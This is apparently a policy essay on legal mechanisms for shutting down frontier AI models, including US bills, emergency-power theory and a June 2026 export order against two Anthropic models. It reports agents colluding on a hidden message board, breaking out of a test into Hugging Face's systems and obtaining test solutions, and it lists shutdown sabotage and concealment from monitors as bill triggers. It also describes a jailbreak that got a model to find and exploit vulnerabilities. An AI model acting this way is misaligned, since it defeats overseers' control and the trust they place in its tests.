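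Winter and Bullock do not support every standby power. They deliberately left out any large expansion of emergency authority, because governments may use it to entrench themselves or punish opponents. They cite a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War in which, in their view, the government appeared to be using powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries to punish a domestic company over a contract negotiation. They also recognise that one might want the executive to take exactly those steps in a real emergency.

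They consider the objection that regulators given a new power will look for reasons to use it. They reply that testing models and hiring experts are hard to abuse, and that elected officials can supervise the regulators. This is convincing for the measures they recommend, but it does not cover a power to switch off a company's main product, which regulators could clearly overuse. A bill that creates such a power has to rely on its own safeguards.

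### The AI Kill Switch Act, step by step

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) quotes Lieu as saying the bill is needed because powerful systems can go rogue and the government needs a clear process for shutting them down.

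The U.S. House of Representatives bill covers companies that offer an AI system to others, if the system meets two financial thresholds. Developing it must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices, and the company and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial services are exempt.

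Winter and Bullock show how quickly a figure like this can go out of date. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The governor had vetoed SB 1047, but if it had become law, correcting the figure would have taken another act of the legislature. The Kill Switch Act addresses this by requiring the Secretary of Homeland Security to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year thereafter.

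Covered companies would have to be able to stop running a model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder steps when there is credible evidence of risk but no incident yet. These could include slowing the model, giving it less computing power, disabling one of its abilities, or moving a hospital or power station that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. These milder steps illustrate the precision argument most clearly, because companies can use them in an emergency only if engineers have already built them.

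The emergency power itself begins with a "covered incident", which can take four forms:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
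- People lose control of it, meaning that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

Three of these require no damage, and the last is very broad. Its examples include a system that changes its own safety restrictions without permission or gains access to its own weights. Read literally, it might also include a coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make the tests pass. The main protection against an absurd order is a requirement that the action be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

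The Secretary decides whether to issue an emergency order, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power to slow or stop any system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, since the Secretary must determine that an incident has occurred. Credible evidence of a future incident might lead a company to use the milder steps, but would not allow the Secretary to issue an emergency order.

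A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department then verifies this, by inspection if necessary, and reports the order to Congress.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Neither the order nor the power behind it expires, and the court has no deadline for ruling, so a company could win its case after its customers had gone elsewhere. The bill has no equivalent of Ackerman's renewal votes, but a limit of, say, 30 days per order would be easy to add.

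A company that defies an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. Other violations could bring penalties of up to $2 million. For a company that barely meets the revenue test, $20 million is about fifteen days of income from the model. For one earning $50 billion a year, it is about three and a half hours. The largest developers would probably worry more about the provision that lets the Attorney General ask a court to enforce the law directly.

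### Testing the trigger on the Hugging Face breach

Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In OpenAI's account, reported in Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), the company was testing internally how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. The models found and linked several security flaws, first in OpenAI's research environment and then in Hugging Face's live systems. They reached a production database and obtained solutions to the test. METR, which investigated the breach, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

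This case is a clear example of what the bill's supporters fear, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not have applied to it.

The first difficulty is that the bill counts an incident only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and the bill's definition requires a controlled environment. A government lawyer could argue that agents inside another company's servers had left any controlled environment, so the exclusion no longer protected OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the evaluation was "other structured testing", which the bill neither defines nor limits to controlled environments. I can't confidently predict which argument would win, and a Secretary deciding in a hurry couldn't either.

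The bill may not cover OpenAI's unreleased model. It applies to a company that offers "such technology" to others and earned $500 million from it the year before. If "such technology" means all the company's large AI systems taken together, the bill covers the unreleased model. But the phrase could also mean the particular model, and one still in the laboratory has no customers or revenue. On that reading, even a released model would not be covered until the following calendar year, and its developer may well have replaced it by then.

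If the bill did apply, the breach would count as a loss of control because the agents were pursuing a goal that OpenAI had not intended. But an order might have come too late, since companies have 15 days to report an incident and an attack by hundreds of agents can be over much sooner. Suspending public access to GPT-5.6 Sol would have inconvenienced its users without stopping the agents running inside OpenAI. An order to stop the internal evaluation would have been useful, but only if the department had learned of the breach while it was still happening.

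The drafters had an excuse, because their text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, although news reports presented the bill as a response to it. The exclusion also has a sensible purpose. Safety researchers provoke models into misbehaving every day, and a company that risked a shutdown order each time they succeeded would soon test less. A better rule would protect a test only while the system stays on computers that the developer owns or has permission to use.

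The mismatch is still a problem for the argument that preparation makes orders precise. Preparation does so only if the people preparing have guessed roughly what kind of emergency is coming, and here the first large incident fell into a gap in the definition of an incident. The annual updates would not close that gap, because they cover only the definitions of companies and systems. Congress would have to pass an amendment, as California would have had to do with SB 1047.

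### Rival American designs

Several other proposals use predicted danger as the trigger. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in the same week. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Like California's SB 53, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage.

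The FRONTIER Act would also require the largest developers to hire independent evaluators licensed by the government and give them access to unredacted records at any time. An evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, who could then consider an emergency order (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). The warning would come from outside the company, and twelve days sooner than the Kill Switch Act requires.

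Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Jacobs describes an emergency authority to stop models that "pose a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed within about two weeks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates it the strongest of the serious bills. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a set amount of human oversight. In effect, officials could ban fully automated AI research.

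The draft's timetable fits poorly with the case for preparation. The Secretary of Commerce would almost immediately get the power to halt models, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into force. Until then, the government would hold the power without most of the new systems meant to inform its use. The sponsors may reasonably think that a badly informed power is better than none while models improve this quickly, but that reasoning supports acting quickly rather than preparing in advance.

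Anthropic asked for a fair statutory process in June, and by October it was circulating its own draft bill. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model only if the danger was imminent, reached the same 50-person or $1 billion mark, and came from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Neither the department nor any other federal agency or official could halt a model on its own.

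*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) objects that the draft bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The criticism seems right about the bar on other agencies, which would presumably have prevented the June order against Anthropic. It is less persuasive about the judge's role, because American courts can issue temporary orders within hours when necessary, and a judge's review of the evidence makes an order harder to abuse and harder to challenge afterwards. Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

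On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists his main proposals. Companies would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would also examine the model, and the government could block it if they found it unsafe. Evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Like Winter and Bullock, Amodei opposes a general pause, citing the same concern about authoritarian states.

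| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What an order can stop | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | The running of a model, and access to it | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Development and deployment | Original in a House committee; Trahan has revised it without Obernolte |
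| SAFE AI Act | Serious and immediate danger | Secretary of Commerce | A dangerous model, including its release | Discussion draft |
| California's recommendations (18 November) | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or serious risk of loss of control | State officials | AI systems judged dangerous | Recommendations |
| Anthropic's October draft | Imminent risk from one of three listed dangers | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Release and use | Draft sent to lawmakers |
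| Amodei's November outline | A model found unsafe in testing | A regulator | Release | Essay |

The designs differ most on when a court gets involved. Anthropic's draft requires a judge to rule before the government acts against the model, while under the Kill Switch Act and the California recommendations the company must comply first and can challenge the order later. California's plan handles expiry best, because its orders would have to end when the danger does. But officials would still decide when the danger has passed, whereas Ackerman's deadlines expire whether or not officials agree.

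David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an established company gets the government to write rules that suit it. The charge has some basis. Audits and resident evaluators are a small expense for Anthropic, which had just raised $81.3 billion in its stock market debut, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), but they could be a heavy one for a new competitor. However, a waiting period before a model can help build its successor would burden the companies with the best models most, including Anthropic. The October draft is better evidence for Sacks, because in it a company proposed the rules for switching off its own products and chose a demanding procedure. The company's interest in the outcome is a reason to read the clauses closely, but it doesn't make involving a judge a bad idea.

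### Powers already in force elsewhere

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also demand safety measures when an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. These powers began to apply in August 2026, and a provider that refuses to comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

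The European Commission's power is closer to ordinary product regulation than to an emergency power. The Commission may open a structured dialogue with the company before demanding anything, and can accept binding commitments instead. It has authority over sales in Europe but cannot halt a training run in Texas. But its fines are tied to turnover, so they grow with the company, which avoids the weakness of the Kill Switch Act's fixed daily penalty.

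South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. Because the order requires a violation, the minister could not use it against a dangerous model whose developer had obeyed the law. The maximum fine for ignoring an order is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is too small to deter a frontier developer.

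China has added AI to its general emergency system, which has four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery. Officials use the same sequence for floods, epidemics and industrial accidents, and the 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security among its concerns. The system is a poor model for legitimacy because it gives officials wide discretion and companies little prospect of independent review. However, it does include planning for recovery, whereas the Kill Switch Act has detailed provisions for turning a model off but no test for when the company may turn it on again.

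In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel proposed amendments for emergency powers over AI in May 2026, and the peer Lord Clement-Jones did the same in September, but the government rejected them.

### Whether Congress will act

None of the American proposals is law. The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, and it lapses unless Congress passes it before new members take their seats on 3 January. Lieu wants a vote before then. Otherwise, he can reintroduce it from a stronger position, since House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators also wanted a power to block models, in a bill that would override state AI laws. The newest House drafts have dropped that idea and would let states keep stronger rules.

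Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but they will need the president's signature or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. In September Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that he has bristled at anything that might hold the industry back. An accord he signed with the leading companies that month relies largely on voluntary measures. With 56 senators, the Democrats would need eleven Republicans to override him, and the SAFE AI Act so far has one Republican sponsor, in the House. Until a bill becomes law, any federal official who wants to stop a model must rely on statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes.

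## The case for letting the executive act first and answer afterwards

Suppose the US government learns on a Saturday night that a new model is copying itself onto servers its developer doesn't control, and no statute clearly lets anyone order those servers shut down. The president could wait for Congress, or give the order and defend it later. People who favour giving the order disagree about what would justify it. Thinkers from John Locke to Carl Schmitt have argued that nobody can write rules in advance for every emergency, so somebody must be able to act without them. Some American law professors would keep the rules but have judges and legislators defer to the executive about what the rules allow. Others think the president should break the law, admit it, and let the public decide what happens next.

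### Locke and Schmitt on what no rule can foresee

The seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke argued that the executive should have a "prerogative" to act for the public good on matters the law does not cover, and sometimes against the law. In *Chaos and Rules*, the legal scholar Oren Gross (2003) sets out Locke's two reasons: legislators cannot anticipate everything a society may need, and they may be too slow to respond to the unexpected. Both reasons apply to AI, because the AI Kill Switch Act's definition of an incident may not cover the Hugging Face breach, and legislators could not amend the law in time to stop a model that copies itself overnight.

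Locke limits the prerogative by requiring the ruler to use it for the public good. But he gives the ruler the benefit of the doubt, and people who think their ruler has abused the power have no judge to appeal to. Their only remedy is revolution, so a company that lost its main product for a month would have little practical recourse.

Schmitt, a German legal theorist who later joined the Nazi Party, went further. In *The Constitution of Law*, Dyzenhaus presents him as claiming that law cannot govern a state of emergency at all. For Schmitt, the sovereign is whoever decides that an emergency exists and what to do about it. On this view, a statute that lists triggers for a shutdown would bind officials only until somebody with enough power decided that the list was incomplete. The difficulty remains even if one rejects Schmitt's politics, because a legislature that defines "loss of control"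 today is guessing what AI systems will be able to do in three years.

Dyzenhaus objects that power without review gets worse when judges approve it. His main example is a South African case from the 1960s. A security law let the police hold people for interrogation for up to 90 days, and they detained Albie Sachs, who later became a judge of the country's Constitutional Court. Two judges ruled that taking away his reading material would amount to punishment, and that the legislature could hardly have intended to punish an unconvicted prisoner. South Africa's highest court overruled them, citing the danger of subversion. Dyzenhaus argues that the decision helped convince the security forces that they could torture detainees with impunity, while the government went on claiming that it respected the rule of law.

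The South African judges were following a respectable precedent. In *Liversidge v. Anderson* (1942), Britain's House of Lords considered a wartime regulation that let a minister detain anyone he had "reasonable cause" to think hostile. The majority held that the minister only had to believe he had reasonable cause, so courts could not examine whether he did. A judge would be doing much the same by upholding an AI shutdown because the Secretary of Homeland Security believed a model was dangerous, without looking at any test results.

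Vermeule (2009), in *Our Schmittian Administrative Law*, replies that American law already contains "black holes", where the executive is free of legal limits, and "grey holes", where legal limits exist but barely constrain it, and that eliminating them is impracticable. He may be right that some will always exist. But the unpredictability of emergencies mainly makes it hard to define in advance what should trigger emergency powers. It is a much weaker reason to think that judges cannot review an order afterwards. Congress can require officials to show a judge their evidence within a week, or adopt Ackerman's renewal votes, without predicting what a model will do.

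### Posner and Vermeule on deference

Eric Posner, a law professor and the son of Richard Posner, defended a less radical position with Vermeule in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They would keep the constitution in force during an emergency but want courts and legislatures to defer to the executive on security policy. According to a critique published by the Brennan Center, an American legal institute, they argue that the executive makes mistakes no more often in a crisis than at other times, whereas courts are more likely to strike the wrong balance in a crisis.

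The executive's advantages are speed, secrecy and trained staff. Eric Posner (2013), in *Deference to the Executive in the United States After September 11*, points out that Congress cannot hold hearings and debate a policy in the middle of an emergency. If it tries, it ends up voting on a bill it has not written or even read, as it did with the bank rescue of 2008. Judges have little experience of national security, and the government won't show them its intelligence for fear of leaks. Speed would matter even more in an attack by AI agents, which could be over before a congressional committee could meet.

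The legal scholar Stephen Holmes objected that people in a hurry need rules more than anyone. When his injured daughter needed a transfusion, one nurse read her blood type aloud from her file and another read the type on the bag of blood, then they swapped and did it again. The check took time, but it guarded against the mistakes people make under pressure. Eric Posner answers that such rules work for situations that recur. Nobody had a protocol for the attacks of 11 September 2001 because nothing like them had happened before, so the government had to improvise.

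This defence of deference holds only for a limited time, as Eric Posner partly concedes. He writes that the case for deference would have been weaker if al-Qaeda had attacked again ten years later, because the government knew more by then. The same should apply to AI. Officials could fairly have asked for latitude the first time agents broke out of a test and attacked another company. After the Hugging Face breach, they can write a protocol, and a court can ask them to explain any failure to follow it.

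The executive's advantage in information is also smaller for AI than for terrorism. The government may know from its spies that a foreign group plans to misuse a model, and judges have reason to defer to the government on that. But the developer usually knows more than the government about what the model can do, and can explain this to a judge as easily as to an official.

### The incentive to find an emergency

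Eric Posner thinks abuse is less of a danger than critics claim, because presidents want to win elections. A president can hide how the government fights terrorism but not whether terrorists are killing people, so voters can judge the results.

This check works poorly for pre-emptive orders against AI, because voters will seldom be able to tell that a shutdown was unnecessary. But if officials leave a model running and it helps someone start an epidemic, voters will know whom to blame. Officials who want to avoid blame will therefore tend to order too many shutdowns.

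Officials also get used to powers that make their work easier. Gross describes how Israeli governments used emergency back-to-work orders to end strikes, often when nothing was urgent, because an order was easier than negotiating. An American official in a dispute with an AI company over a contract or a regulation might find a shutdown order just as convenient.

Eric Posner would reply that he asks only for a presumption. He says nobody believes that the executive should be completely unconstrained, and American courts eventually resisted some of the policies adopted after 2001. But by his own account, the courts deferred almost entirely to the executive for the first five to seven years, and most AI models become obsolete much sooner than that.

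He doesn't expect the president's own lawyers to fill the gap. In 2011 the head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told President Obama that continued military action in Libya would break the War Powers Act. Obama relied on other officials who disagreed, and carried on.

A review of the book, *“Quotidian” Judges vs. Al-Qaeda*, proposes a middle course, in which judges check only that the executive's action is reasonable. This suits AI orders better than near-total deference. A judge would decide whether officials had evidence from which a sensible person could conclude that a model might be able to design a pathogen, without having to settle whether it really could. Applying the test takes hours or days rather than months, and judges would use it to stop an order that was really about a contract.

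### Gross on breaking the law openly

Gross suspects that under both approaches, when lawyers stretch the law to permit an emergency measure, officials later use the stretched version in ordinary cases. He would rather keep the law intact and have officials break it openly. An official who thinks a catastrophe is coming does what is necessary, then tells the public that it was illegal and explains why they did it. The public, usually through its legislators, decides whether to approve. If it approves, the legislature can protect the official from lawsuits and prosecution. Otherwise, the official may have to resign, pay damages or go to prison.

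His clearest example is an American naval case, *Little v. Barreme* (1804). During hostilities with France, Congress had let the navy seize ships sailing to French ports. President Adams ordered captains to seize ships sailing from those ports as well. Captain George Little captured a Danish-flagged ship coming from a French port. The Supreme Court held that a presidential order could not make the seizure legal, and made Little pay damages. Congress later chose to reimburse him with interest, which left the law's meaning unchanged.

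Applied to AI, this approach does not depend on legislators having foreseen the right danger, and it leaves no standing power for later officials to abuse. An official who risks prison is also unlikely to close a data centre over a one-in-10,000 suspicion, however large the potential harm. Gross regards officials' uncertainty about whether they will be punished as a benefit, because it discourages illegal action without ruling it out.

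Secrecy is the main difficulty. The public can only ratify what it knows about, and Gross requires full disclosure. Thomas Jefferson, one of his examples, believed that buying Louisiana from France in 1803 went beyond the constitution, but Gross admits that Jefferson said so in a private letter. Officials could not easily hide the shutdown of an AI model, since every customer would notice within minutes, but they could hide the evidence behind it, sometimes with good reason. For example, a government that shut down a model for designing a new pathogen couldn't publish the design.

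A chapter in the essay collection *Democracy and Homeland Security* offers a partial answer. It argues that courts should balance liberty against security and also limit government secrecy so that citizens can examine what officials did. In an AI case, a judge or a congressional committee could see the pathogen evidence in private while the public learned who gave the order, what kind of danger it addressed and which law it broke. Citizens would have to trust someone else's reading of the evidence, which is less than Gross wants but more than having only the official's word.

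A more practical problem is that Gross's examples involve officials who carry out the illegal act themselves. An order to suspend a model normally works because the developer obeys it. If the president admits that the order is illegal, the developer's lawyers may advise it to refuse, and its customers may sue if it complies. If the developer refused, the government would have to send people to the data centre to cut the power.

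The threat of punishment has also weakened since Little's day. Gross notes that when a court orders a federal official to pay damages for violating someone's rights, the government now almost always covers them. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. Gross's approach may still restrain a deputy secretary, but it restrains a president mainly through impeachment and elections.

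### What a president could already use

Presidents look for a statute that authorizes what they want to do, and hardly ever say that they are breaking the law. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) surveys the US statutes that might apply and concludes that they could not support a complete system of control over frontier AI, though several could support parts of one.

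Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War so that factories would fill military orders first. The act clearly lets the government put its own contracts ahead of a company's other work, as the government did for masks and ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic. It also lets the government demand information. President Biden used that power to make AI developers report on their training runs and safety tests, although earlier administrations had mostly used it for one-off surveys of defence industries. Congress has widened the act's definition of "national defense" to include protecting critical infrastructure, so a president could probably connect the act to a model that is good at cyberattacks.

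The act is a much more doubtful basis for stopping a model. It lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. Bullock and colleagues consider whether the government could reserve scarce chips for developers that meet safety conditions, or order other developers to put different work first. They say this would be an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the act, and no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. Critics of Biden's reporting rule objected that the act concerns production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues found that objection weak against a demand for information, but it would be considerably stronger against an order to stop work. The act also needs periodic renewal, and the 2019 renewal ran until September 2025, so any later order depends on a further extension.

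Congress passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) in 1977. It lets the president block or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest, but only after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. Presidents have mostly used the act for sanctions, and it clearly lets them forbid an American cloud company to rent chips to a hostile foreign firm. Biden also relied on it for a plan to make cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers.

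IEEPA is poorly suited to domestic dangers. If an American company trains a model in Texas on its own chips for American customers, there is no obvious foreign property involved, and the risk that the model escapes its developer's control is not a foreign threat. A president could point to the company's foreign shareholders, but that reading would extend the act to almost every large business in the country. The act also exempts "information" and "informational materials", and it is unclear whether model weights count as either.

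Export control law governs goods and software that have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone sends a listed item abroad or shows it to a foreigner inside the United States, which also counts as an export. It can impose a licence requirement on a company at once by sending an "is informed" letter, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. The department did this in August 2022 to control Nvidia's sales of certain chips to China and Russia. Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips.

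Officials can clearly use these powers over chips and unpublished software that would otherwise go abroad, but the powers give them no general authority to stop Americans from using an American model. The rules also mostly exempt published software, so they do little about a model whose weights anyone can download. An order against publishing the weights would raise a free-speech problem, because in the 1990s courts struck down export rules that barred people from publishing encryption software. Bullock and colleagues think model weights may get less protection, since they control what a computer does and no human can read them.

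Speed has not always made these controls effective. After the department restricted AI chips more broadly in October 2022, Nvidia modified its best products to comply and sold the new versions to China. The department did not announce a ban on the modified chips until October 2023.

The most literal legal authority for switching off a data centre is a section of the Communications Act of 1934. It lets the president, in a national emergency, shut down certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and could aid navigation over more than five miles. Most computers and servers arguably fit that description. Bullock and colleagues doubt that courts would accept this argument and think a president is unlikely to try it.

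### The tariff ruling

President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then used one of these statutes, IEEPA, to impose tariffs on imports from almost every country. The government argued that the power to "regulate" imports includes a power to tax them. In February 2026, the Supreme Court rejected that argument by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*.

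The six justices relied mainly on the text. IEEPA lists nine actions a president may take, such as blocking, prohibiting and regulating, and the list does not mention tariffs. Tariffs are taxes, and the constitution gives the power to tax to Congress. The government could not name any other statute in which "regulate" included taxing, and no president had found such a power in IEEPA in almost fifty years.

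Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, also relied on the "major questions" doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic or political importance. The government asked for an exception for emergency statutes, whose purpose is to give the president room to deal with the unforeseen. Roberts refused, quoting Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He added that Congress can end a declared emergency over the president's objection only with enough votes to override a veto. Only three of the nine justices endorsed this part of the opinion, because the other three in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. However, a majority had rejected a similar government argument in 2023, when the court stopped Biden from cancelling $430 billion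 of student debt.

The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) calls the holding narrow but significant. It is narrow because the U.S. Supreme Court expressly declined to define the limits of the president's power to regulate imports, and it treated blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as normal uses of IEEPA. A president who used IEEPA to ban sales of a dangerous model to foreigners would be using one of the listed powers, and the ruling would be little help to a challenger.

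An order to halt training inside the United States would be harder to defend in court. If the government relied on the Defense Production Act, it would have to argue that the power to allocate facilities includes a power to stop a technology, and no president has used the act that way. The court counted similar gaps in the text and in past practice against the tariffs.

The government would still have arguments. The tariff ruling relied heavily on Congress's control of taxation, and halting a training run is not a tax. Justice Kavanaugh, in a dissent that Justices Thomas and Alito joined, would have read IEEPA more generously because it concerns foreign affairs. Justice Gorsuch also pointed out that Justices Kagan and Sotomayor had read broad statutes generously in earlier crises, including one they thought allowed a vaccine mandate for 84 million workers. If a model were visibly spreading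 from server to server, some of these justices might well uphold an order with a thin legal basis.

Courts might also rule too late to matter. Trump imposed the first of the tariffs in February 2025, and the court ruled a year later, even though it had agreed to hear the case quickly. A thirty-day suspension of a model imposed at the same time would have ended eleven months before the ruling. That delay helps in a real emergency, because the order can achieve its purpose before anyone can strike it down. If the order was a mistake, the delay hurts the company, as it would under the Kill Switch Act.

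The ruling also gives presidents a reason to describe a domestic danger as foreign, since the powers courts are now most likely to uphold are those over foreign dealings. Gross would see this as bending the law in a way that damages it, and would prefer a president who admitted that no statute applied. The Commerce Department framed its June 2026 order against Anthropic around foreigners.

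## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were three days old when the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using them. Anthropic had released them on 9 June 2026 as two versions of one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts. The company gave it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was available to everyone, but smaller AI systems called classifiers checked users' requests and diverted those about hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8.

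Officials already had doubts about Anthropic's choice of partners. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for an earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic cut off a telecoms company soon after the government asked. Before Fable came out, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls. But the government had also helped test Fable, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

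### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells its models to cloud customers. Amazon researchers tested Fable the week it launched and found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic about the problem. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with the White House about something else, and officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

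There are conflicting accounts of what happened on Friday 12 June. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing only a national security threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline for everyone.

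That Sunday more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about his evidence and legal authority. Two of the four members, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later.

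According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations on 26 June, but kept the right to change the list "at any time". The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable, which had stayed offline, became available to the public again on 1 July.

In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised, among other things, earlier access for government testers, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing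 power for government research.

It is hard to tell which of these changes mattered. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, found it unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government before the first relaxation. If the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, the classifier was a small fix, and the promises may have mattered more.

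### How a licence rule became a shutdown

Lutnick imposed a licence requirement through an "is informed" letter, as the department had done with Nvidia's chips in 2022. He never ordered Anthropic to switch anything off. The copy of the letter that reporters obtained cites two sources of authority. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Just Security had thought that Act the most likely basis, and an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that section before. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

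The licence requirement covered every destination and every "foreign person", wherever they were. It applied to foreign persons inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, which counts showing them controlled technology as an export. US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons under the rule, but people on temporary work visas are, and Anthropic employs foreign nationals.

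American customers could legally have kept using both models. But Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners, the requirement applied immediately, and Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties. The letter explained how to apply for licences, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could not realistically apply for one for every user that evening.

Lutnick's second letter avoided this problem for Mythos. It exempted named organisations and their foreign employees, so Anthropic only had to know which organisation a customer belonged to. Lutnick could have done the same on 12 June, when about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing and Anthropic knew who they were. Exempting named organisations would have done little for Fable, because anyone could use it.

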